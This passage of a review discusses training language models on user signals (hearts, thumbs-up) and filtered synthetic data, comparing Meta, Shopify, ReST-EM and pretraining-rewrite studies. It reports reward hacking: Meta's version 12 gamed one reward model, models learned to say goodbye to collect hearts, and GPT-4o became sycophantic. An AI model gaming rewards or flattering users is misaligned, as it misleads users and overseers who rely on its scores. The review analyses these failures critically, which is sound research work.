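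They chose hearts because new users who gave hearts to a larger share of the chatbot's messages on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. A share ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and people who enjoy the product would probably both give more hearts and keep using it.

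Only about one message in 1,000 receives a heart, but the researchers raised the share to 10% in their training set of a million examples. They tested the resulting model on ten new chatbot versions that Meta had not trained on hearts. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in the rate of hearts was 0.95.

The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They used the same rewards for helpfulness and safety in all three and varied only the weight of the love reward. At each step, the model generated four candidate answers and was trained on the best, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The paper calls this reinforcement learning, but the method is close to rejection-sampling fine-tuning, so the results apply fairly directly to filters.

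| | No love reward | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in love reactions | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The first row comes from an A/B test with about a million prompts for each version. An increase of 28% means roughly 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 37% for the heavier weight and from 1% to 19% for the lighter one. The calculation treats messages as independent, but one person can send many, so the true uncertainty is larger.

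People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The trained models therefore said goodbye more often. The version with the heavier weight sometimes did so at every turn, particularly when the user's message was unclear. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Composer, by contrast, asked too many questions, because its reward penalised bad edits but not questions.

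Han and colleagues highlight a tradeoff in their abstract, but write in their introduction that the 28% increase came with helpfulness and safety maintained. The table does not support the claim in the introduction, because the helpfulness score clearly fell as the love reward grew. The paper's figure of a 16% loss means little, since the score has no natural zero. Han and colleagues recommend the lighter weight on the love reward, which gave about a third of the gain with a much smaller fall in helpfulness.

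The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, and the answers became more cheerful. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for tone. They chose hearts because users who gave them were more likely to return, but they do not report whether users of the trained models were more likely to return. That correlation, observed in ordinary use, may not hold once a model learns to get hearts by saying goodbye.

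### User signals as a filter for candidate answers

In a second Meta project, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) decided against using such signals as a direct reward. *CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 versions of the model behind AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The goal was engagement, measured by how regularly and how much people used the characters. In week-long A/B tests after the public launch, seven of eight new versions raised engagement.

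Version 12 was the exception. The reward model for user conversations scored its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, far above the usual 50–65%. But usage fell by 2.9%, and a second reward model, for conversations with Meta's own testers, scored the new answers higher only 43.7% of the time. The new version had learned to score well on one reward model rather than to satisfy users. Meta then set a limit of 65% on the first rate and treated a gap between the two reward models as a warning. The limit is a sensible precaution, though it rests on a single clear failure.

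Nie and colleagues had also trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or would continue the conversation within ten minutes. They found four biases in these signals:

- **Delay:** users tend to rate the final answer and not the question that made it possible, so the predictor favours long answers over questions.
- **Endings:** users often give a thumbs-up as they leave, when the conversation is full of thanks and flattery.
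- **Topic:** the ratio of praise to complaint differs between, for example, romantic role-play and image requests, so the predictor can score the topic instead of the answer.
- **Earlier messages:** the predictor gives too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed.

Meta therefore relied mainly on the preferences of trained annotators, and used the two predictors only as extra scores when it selected training data. It selected the data by rejection sampling on real users' messages, keeping the best candidate answer to each message only if its score exceeded a threshold. Each real user sees only one answer, but this method lets the developer generate as many candidates as it wants for a logged message and estimate how the user would have reacted to each.

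Ranking answers to the same message removes some of the bias. A popular topic or a cheerful user raises every candidate's score by about the same amount, so it does not change which one ranks first. It can still affect whether that candidate passes the threshold, so the kept set could contain too many conversations on popular topics. Ranking does not remove the first two biases, because they favour a long answer or a warm farewell over other candidates for the same message. Nie and colleagues say that using the signals this way prevents over-optimisation, but they did not A/B test that change alone.

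Their results also show how quickly a filter can go out of date. A preference model trained on data up to September 2024 chose the annotators' preferred answer 61% of the time in live chats from its last batch of data, but only 50–51% of the time in three later batches, no better than guessing. In another test, reinforcement learning on messages from the latest version's users produced 10.6% more use than training on messages from earlier versions' users.

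### Success labels at Shopify

The logs from Sidekick, Shopify's assistant for merchants, were a problem because they contained no failures. One of Sidekick's skills turns a request such as "customers who bought twice this year" into Shopify's query language. Shopify fine-tuned an open model for this task on tens of thousands of real queries, all of which had passed its evaluation.

Some requests are impossible to fulfill, such as finding the customers who are doctors, because Shopify does not store customers' occupations. The training data contained no refusals, and the model wrote a query anyway. The query ran and returned nobody, so the merchant would conclude that none of the shop's customers were doctors. Shopify says in another post that merchants' interactions directly signal whether the output is any good. They cannot signal the error here, because the merchant sees a valid-looking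 result and does not know what the database contains.

Shopify had people at the data company Toloka label about 600 ordinary requests and 602 that the model should refuse. Shopify first added these examples to the production data. The same request could then appear twice, once with a query marked as a success and once with a refusal, and the model learned from both.

To resolve the conflicts, Shopify gave four large language models examples of the human labels and had them review the whole training set. The models sorted problem requests by whether the request needed more context, needed a missing feature, was meant for another skill or was ambiguous. Shopify changed a label only if all four models agreed on the decision and gave consistent reasons. Otherwise, it left the example out.

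The skill's evaluation score rose from 0.619 for the original model to 0.798. Simply merging the two sources gave 0.762 from the same starting point, so the four judges account for only 0.036 of the gain. Much of the rest probably came from having any refusals in the data. Requiring unanimity also discards the requests on which judges disagree, which are likely to be the borderline ones that the model most needs to learn.

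The final model recognised 86.3% of impossible requests, which it should refuse, with a false-positive rate of 4.6%. If that rate is the share of valid requests that it refused, and 5% of all requests are impossible, the precision formula implies that about half of all refusals would go to merchants whose request was valid. Shopify does not say how common impossible requests are.

### Differences between the products

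The table compares the signals and the main protection against errors in them.

| Product | Signal | When it arrives | What the user can judge | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer | Reactions to edits (full reward secret) | Within an hour | Whether the code seems to work | Tests before release, monitoring of edit rates |
| GPT-4o | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | After an answer | Whether the answer is pleasant and plausible | Tests and expert review, which did not stop the release |
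| Meta AI | Love reactions | Often at the end of a chat | Tone, and some facts | Separate rewards for helpfulness and safety |
| Meta's AI characters | Thumbs-up, continued chat | Within ten minutes for continued chat | Whether the chat is enjoyable | Annotators' preferences, limit on the reward model's preference rate |
| Sidekick | Queries that passed evaluation | Not stated | The list of customers, but not what data exists | Human refusals, four unanimous judges |

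The reliability of feedback depended more on what users could see than on how quickly they gave it. Thumbs-up ratings can arrive within seconds, but they still contributed to the sycophancy in GPT-4o. A programmer can run Composer's code, whereas someone who receives flattering advice may never learn that it was bad. Programmers can still miss security flaws, as the popular but insecure answers on Stack Overflow showed.

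The safeguards that worked measured something that the training signal did not reward. Cursor noticed the needless questions because it tracked how often Composer made edits, and Meta could have recognised the problem with version 12 from its second reward model. OpenAI's A/B tests failed because they measured the same kind of user approval that training had rewarded. Williams and colleagues had used simulated users to show a similar weakness in standard sycophancy tests.

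Waiting longer can improve a feedback signal. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours without supervision, and expect feedback to become rarer but clearer because users will judge a finished job. A developer could also check whether an edit is still in the code a month later. In reinforcement learning, such a delay would be a problem, because Cursor would have replaced the model that produced the data many times by then. The delay matters less to a developer who filters data before training, because a program that has worked for a month is still a good example, whichever version of the model wrote it.

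## Comparisons of filtered synthetic data with human data

All these companies still depended on people for requests, ratings or labels, so whether synthetic data can replace human data depends on which human contribution it would replace. A model can write answers to problems that people wrote, rewrite source text such as web pages, or take over judging by writing tests and rating answers.

A fair comparison changes only the part of the work that the model takes over, but few studies control for all of the other differences. A person usually writes one solution to a problem and a model can write ten, so the two training sets should have the same number of examples. They should also cover the same problems, because a model's correct answers come mostly from problems it finds easy. The computing budget should include the compute used to generate and check the text. The choice of generator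 also matters, because a strong model has learned from a huge amount of human text and can pass some of that knowledge to a smaller one.

### Answers to problems that people wrote

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, compared a model's own solutions with human ones. They used Google's PaLM 2 models, 7,500 problems from MATH and 2,342 introductory programming problems from a collection called APPS. Their method, ReST-EM, is a form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning that repeats two steps:

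1. **Generate.** The model writes 32 solutions to each mathematics problem or 64 to each programming problem. A program checks them and keeps at most ten correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems do not dominate.
2. **Improve.** The researchers fine-tune the original model on the kept solutions and use the result to generate the next batch.

The "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a statistical method for fitting a model in alternating steps. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model gives solution y to problem x, and let r(x, y) be 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The Generate step draws from a distribution q with

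q(y | x) proportional to r(x, y) × p(y | x)

which is the model's own distribution with the wrong solutions removed. The Improve step moves p towards q. If both steps are exact, each round raises or maintains a lower bound on the log of the model's chance of success. That guarantee covers the training problems, not new ones.

Fine-tuning on the model's solutions beat fine-tuning on human solutions in both subjects. ReST-EM raised test accuracy by about 6 points, and by slightly more for the larger model. On MATH, the larger model reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3%, so repeating the cycle helped a little.

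On APPS, most of the gain came from the first round. The second round lowered the test score, though the score on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect the model overfitted, since APPS has about a third as many training problems as MATH.

The main comparison gave the model an advantage because it used up to ten model-written solutions per problem but only one human-written solution. The researchers therefore took the roughly 5,000 MATH problems that the model had solved at least once, and compared training on one human solution per problem with training on one randomly chosen correct solution from the model. The model's solutions still produced better results. The researchers suggest that a model learns more easily from text close to what it would write itself, and Setlur and colleagues explained a similar result the same way. However, the smaller PaLM 2 model also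 learned more from the larger one's solutions than from human ones, so the solutions don't have to come from the model being trained.

This comparison excludes the roughly one-third of problems for which the model produced no correct solution. Only human solutions are available for these, and the experiment does not measure how useful those solutions are. People also wrote all the problems and reference answers, and Singh and colleagues list the need for problems and a reward as limitations.

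Newer experiments had similar results. Gureja and colleagues fine-tuned models on human and synthetic solutions to the same programming problems, and the models' scores were within one point of each other. This is a more direct comparison than the one in *SelfCodeAlign*, where the human code came from different tasks. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) used a model to replace only the answers, which greatly improved the trained model. It attributes the gain to better formatting and good step-by-step reasoning. When a model also replaced the questions in Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, performance fell slightly because some of the new questions were poor.

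The three studies compare models with human solutions that already existed, many of which were probably meant for readers who needed only a short explanation. A person asked to write detailed training examples might do much better, but that would cost more, and none of the studies tests it.

### Replacing the last tenth

A small amount of human data can matter a great deal in tasks without an automatic check. *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024) studied fact verification, where a model decides whether a passage supports a claim, and question answering based on a passage. GPT-3.5 generated labeled claims or question-answer pairs from the passages. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on mixtures of human and synthetic examples, keeping the total number fixed.

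On almost all of the eight data sets, replacing up to 90% of the human examples with synthetic ones did little harm, but replacing the last 10% lowered performance considerably. In a training set of 5,000 examples, replacing 125 synthetic examples with human ones reliably improved performance. Human examples also helped when the training and test examples came from different data sets, so the benefit did not come only from learning one data set's quirks.

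Ashok and May also estimated an exchange rate between the two kinds of data. They fitted the curve

score = a₀ + a₁ × ln(number of synthetic examples)

to models trained on synthetic data alone. They then added 200 human examples and used the curve to find how many synthetic ones would have produced the same gain. The median was 16,905 for WANLI, a set of sentence pairs that test logical inference, and 36,901 for questions about fairy tales, but only 237 for FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia. At the WANLI rate, a human example is the better buy if it costs less than about 85 times as much as a synthetic one.

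The logarithm makes these numbers very sensitive to the gain from each doubling of the synthetic data. If doubling adds one point, matching a five-point gain from human examples takes 32 times as much synthetic data. If it adds half a point, matching the same gain takes 1,024 times as much. A huge exchange rate can therefore mean that more synthetic data has stopped helping, and Ashok and May advise against taking the figures literally.

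The pipeline they describe has no step that checks GPT-3.5's labels, so these results concern unfiltered data. The human examples may have helped by correcting GPT-3.5's mistakes or by showing how the annotators applied the labels, and a good filter might provide some of the same benefit. In the theory of self-consuming loops, a small share of reference data can also have a large effect, but that result concerns many rounds of training, and these models were trained only once.

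The loss from using only synthetic data also depends on the generator. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026), which studies text classification in many languages, found performance differences of up to 2% between training on human and synthetic data when Gemma and Qwen models wrote the synthetic examples. The differences in its main experiments were much larger.

Synthetic text also differs from human text in ways that an accuracy score can miss. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), models' answers to general questions were about three times as long as people's, but their vocabulary grew much more slowly as the amount of text increased. Their variety in meaning was only slightly lower, at 0.95 compared with 0.97 for people's answers. Ashok and May found that GPT-3.5 reused more of the passage's wording than people did. Its fact-verification claims included fewer duplicates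 than the human ones but still made worse training data, so variety alone is a poor measure of quality.

### Rewriting human text for pretraining

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, uses far more data than later stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection. Developers now add rewrites to this collection, which they make by giving a model a web page and asking for a clearer version, a list of questions and answers, or a tutorial. The facts and topics mostly come from the page's human author. Developers rarely filter rewrites with votes or tests, because most pages have no answer key and there are far too many for people to rate. The evidence on rewriting therefore mostly covers synthetic data filtered with a few simple rules, and we can learn little from it about verification.

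In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. They compared ordinary web text with two kinds of rewrite, one in clear encyclopedic prose and one in question-and-answer form. They also tested textbook-style chapters that a model wrote from outlines and keywords. They measured each model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, on varied human texts.

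Training on rewrites alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on textbook-style text alone was clearly worse. Mixing synthetic text with web text worked much better. At large data budgets, a model trained on one third rewrites and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than a model trained on web text alone. The best share of rewrites settled around 30%. The best share of textbook-style text was often below 5% in small training runs and rose with scale.

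The speed-up does not account for the compute used to produce the rewrites. The web text was also unfiltered, so some of the benefit may have come from cleaning up bad pages, which a developer could discard instead. Kang and colleagues examined only one round of training, so their results do not show what happens when later models rewrite earlier models' output.

In *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, DatologyAI (2025) reports gains from its own rewriting system, BeyondWeb. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 40% BeyondWeb text and 60% web text needed 7.7 times less training to match a model trained on web text alone. DatologyAI, which sells data curation, rewrote carefully selected pages, while the comparison model was trained on lightly filtered ones. The result therefore combines the effects of selection and rewriting.

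Its smaller experiments separate the two better. Each model had 1 billion parameters and was trained on 20 billion tokens, and the human text came from the same high-quality selection.

| Training text | Average accuracy on 14 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 10 billion human tokens, read twice | 45.5% |
| 20 billion human tokens | 46.2% |
| Half human text, half a model's continuations of it | 46.2% |
| Half human text, half summaries of it | 46.7% |
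| Half human text, half rewrites of it | 49.2% |
| Half human text, half BeyondWeb | 50.4% |

Training once on 10 billion tokens of human text and then on rewrites of it worked much better than training on the originals twice, and also better than training on 20 billion tokens of human text. Using continuations instead of rewrites only matched the 20 billion tokens of human text, even though the model that wrote the continuations had been trained on far more than that. DatologyAI concludes that well-designed synthetic data can overcome a shortage of good web text. The result supports that conclusion when text is scarce, but 10 billion tokens is a tiny fraction of what the leading developers use.

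### Why studies disagree about the best share

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, found the best results with 60–80% synthetic text, twice the share that Kang and colleagues recommend. They had a model turn web pages into mathematics problems, tables, lists of frequently asked questions and tutorials. They then trained 1.2-billion-parameter models and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks.

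| Format | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web text |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| FAQs | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

A model trained only on the original pages scored 11.82, lower than models trained on any of the four synthetic formats alone. A model trained on DCLM, a better web collection, scored 13.77 and beat three of those four. Web text mainly helped with everyday language and common sense. The synthetic formats helped most with factual questions and reading comprehension, partly because they resemble the tests.

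That resemblance probably explains much of the disagreement. Kang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts ordinary human text, which penalises a model trained on too little of it. Niklaus and colleagues mostly measured how well a model answers questions.

The studies largely agree that larger rewriting models do not reliably produce better text. Kang and colleagues found that a model with 8 billion parameters wrote more useful text than one with 3 billion, but a 70-billion-parameter model brought no further gain and did worse on encyclopedic rewrites. DatologyAI saw little improvement above 3 billion parameters. Niklaus and colleagues saw none above 1 billion for most instructions, although a complicated instruction that required planning worked better with 4 billion.

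Niklaus and colleagues also found that the model with less complete outputs produced better training data. They asked two small models for mathematics problems with solutions. All of the sampled outputs from Qwen3 had both parts, while only 68% of those from SmolLM2 had a complete solution, yet training on SmolLM2's text produced better models. Of 1,000 Qwen3 outputs, 115 started with the same introductory text, whereas SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. A filter that required a complete solution would have removed about a third of the better data. The researchers did not test such a filter, and SmolLM2 had been trained on rewriting tasks, which may partly explain the result. But the finding agrees with experiments on code and reasoning in which strict filters removed useful variety.

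### A model that surpassed its rewriter

If rewrites only passed on what the rewriter knows, the rewriter's ability would limit any model trained on them. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, tested this and also counted the cost of rewriting. For a model with N parameters that reads D tokens, of which a share R are rewrites by a model with Nᵣ parameters, the total number of arithmetic operations is about

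6ND + 4NᵣRD

The first term is the compute used for training. The second is the compute used to read each original page and write the new version. If the trained model and the rewriter are the same size and R is 32%, rewriting adds about 21% to the training compute. If the trained model has 22 billion parameters and the rewriter 1.7 billion, it adds less than 2%. Rewriting therefore adds proportionally less compute as the trained model grows.

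Roberts and colleagues trained many small models on filtered educational web pages and SmolLM2's rewrites of them, then fitted a formula that predicts loss from model size, data and the share of rewrites. For general web text, the best share of rewrites rose from under 10% at the smallest budget to 32% at the largest. The formula gives a limit of 77% for question answering, and for mathematics and code the best share reached 100%. The results for general web text and question answering are close to those of Kang and colleagues and Niklaus and colleagues, which supports the explanation that the best share depends on the test. The best share is higher for mathematics and code partly because SmolLM2 was trained on good collections of both, and the educational web pages contained less of either.

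Roberts and colleagues then trained a 22-billion-parameter model with 32% rewrites, using 33 times as much computation as the largest run used to derive the formula. Its loss, measured in bits per byte (lower is better), was within 1.1% of the formula's prediction. It scored 0.983, compared with 1.061 for a model of the same size trained only on web text. It beat SmolLM2 on 10 of 16 kinds of text with about a tenth of the training computation, but it was also 13 times as large, which makes those wins less surprising. SmolLM2 was still slightly better on average, at 0.972, mainly because of a large lead on code.

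A second experiment is better evidence that rewriting helps by itself. The researchers limited the human text to 5 billion tokens and trained a rewriter on that text alone. They then taught it to follow instructions using 1,000 pages rewritten by a stronger model. These pages could add only a little outside knowledge. Finally, they trained a new model of the same size as the rewriter on both the human text and the rewrites. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the new model beat both the rewriter and the best model trained only on repeated passes over the human text.

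The rewriter had almost no knowledge missing from the 5 billion tokens, so the gain must have come largely from presenting the same information in new forms. Models began to overfit after about three passes over the text, and rewrites delayed this. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% with a training budget of three passes to 71% with a budget of 24. For question answering, however, human text alone remained best for budgets of up to six passes.

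Roberts and colleagues built the human collection only from web pages archived before 2023, to keep out model-written text. That works for an experiment, but a developer who did the same would have no human text about later events.

### Who writes the problems and tests

An experiment can remove human answers and still rely on human judgment about which answers are right. ReST-EM relies on that judgment through its answer keys and programming tests. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, tried to reduce this reliance by training one model in two roles on real code repositories.

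In the first role, the model breaks the code and then weakens or removes some of the tests that would reveal the damage. Programs check that a minimum number of tests pass before the change and fail after it, and that every altered file contributes to the failure. In the second role, the model sees the test code that has gone missing and tries to repair the program until the original tests pass. If a share s of its attempts succeed, the reward for creating the bug is

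1 − 1.8s, if s is above 0 and below 1

The model gets a reward of 0.78 for creating a bug that it fixes one time in eight, and 0.10 for one that it fixes half the time. The reward is −0.8 for a bug that it always or never fixes and −1 for an invalid one. The model therefore learns to create bugs that are hard but possible to fix.

Self-play training raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The model stayed ahead of one trained on human bug reports and tests with the same settings and repositories. The two did not have an equal supply of tasks, because self-play keeps producing new bugs suited to the model's current ability. Training only on bugs from earlier rounds gave worse results, so the fresh supply explains part of the gain.

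The method needs no human-written bug reports or instructions for running the tests. But every test file must already exist in the original repository, so the human programmers who wrote those files still decided what counts as correct behaviour. Wei and colleagues argue that real code is essential. They say that someone limited to a Python interpreter would eventually learn everything about Python, but not the much larger body of experience contained in real software.

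### Human judgment that may not be human

Ratings are harder to replace with a program, so developers pay people to provide them. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, for 404 Media, that some of these people have had a model do the work. OpenAI's contractors rate and criticise ChatGPT's answers, and the projects can include more than ten thousand people, according to an internal document. Two of three contractors working on OpenAI projects said others had lost their jobs for using AI, and one admitted using it and shared what they described as their termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said its contracts ban the practice and it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule.

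Other contractors look for AI use by hand. Their instructions forbid automatic detectors as unreliable and tell them to judge the overall pattern of signs, such as repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously fast work. These checks would miss someone who asks a model which answer is better and then selects that answer. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, said they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst.

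The article doesn't estimate how common any of this is, but even a moderate amount could distort a study of whether models can replace human raters. Suppose an AI judge agrees with careful human raters 70% of the time, and 20% of the supposedly human ratings are copied from that judge. The measured agreement would be 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100% = 76%, which would make the judge look like a better substitute for human raters than it is.

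### Style and the choice of judges

Even honest human raters may want different things. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, 2025) asked three AI models and writers trained in graduate creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors in up to 450 words. 28 trained writers and 516 other college-educated readers compared the results without knowing who had written them.

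When the models worked from instructions and examples, the trained writers strongly preferred human writing, choosing the AI excerpt for quality only about a quarter of the time. The other readers favoured the AI excerpts overall, choosing them 50% to 62% of the time depending on the model. A filter based on the other readers' votes would therefore have kept prose that the trained writers rejected. The other readers also agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance.

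The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of individual authors. The trained writers now preferred ChatGPT's excerpts too, choosing them about 58% of the time for quality and 74% for similarity to the author's style. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar reversal among expert judges, who preferred human writing 82.7% of the time before fine-tuning and AI writing afterwards.

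Both studies compare finished texts, so they do not show that a model trained on AI fiction would write as well as one trained on human fiction. The improvement also came from fine-tuning on human books. A commercial detector identified 97% of the excerpts written from instructions as AI-generated, but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned model. This difference supports the decision to keep detectors out of the contractors' reviews.

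### Results by domain

None of these experiments tests whether synthetic data can supply new knowledge about the world. Rewriting can make a page easier to learn from, and a generator can add facts it learned elsewhere, but neither can supply facts that no one has recorded. A model can sometimes discover new facts by acting. For example, if a software library changes, an agent can run the new version and keep the fixes that work. But a model cannot learn about a new law or a patient's reaction to a drug until someone has recorded it.

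| Domain | What synthetic data replaced | What people still supplied | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable tasks, such as mathematics and code | Written solutions, and in one case bug reports | Most problems, answer keys, tests and repositories | Human solutions to problems the model cannot solve |
| Factual questions | Up to about 90% of examples at little cost | Source passages and a small share of the examples | Effect of checking the synthetic labels |
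| Style and taste | Short passages that experts liked, after fine-tuning on books | The books and the judgment of quality | Models trained on the synthetic passages |
| New knowledge | Some experience that a program can check | Observations of the world and records of them | A direct comparison with new human data |
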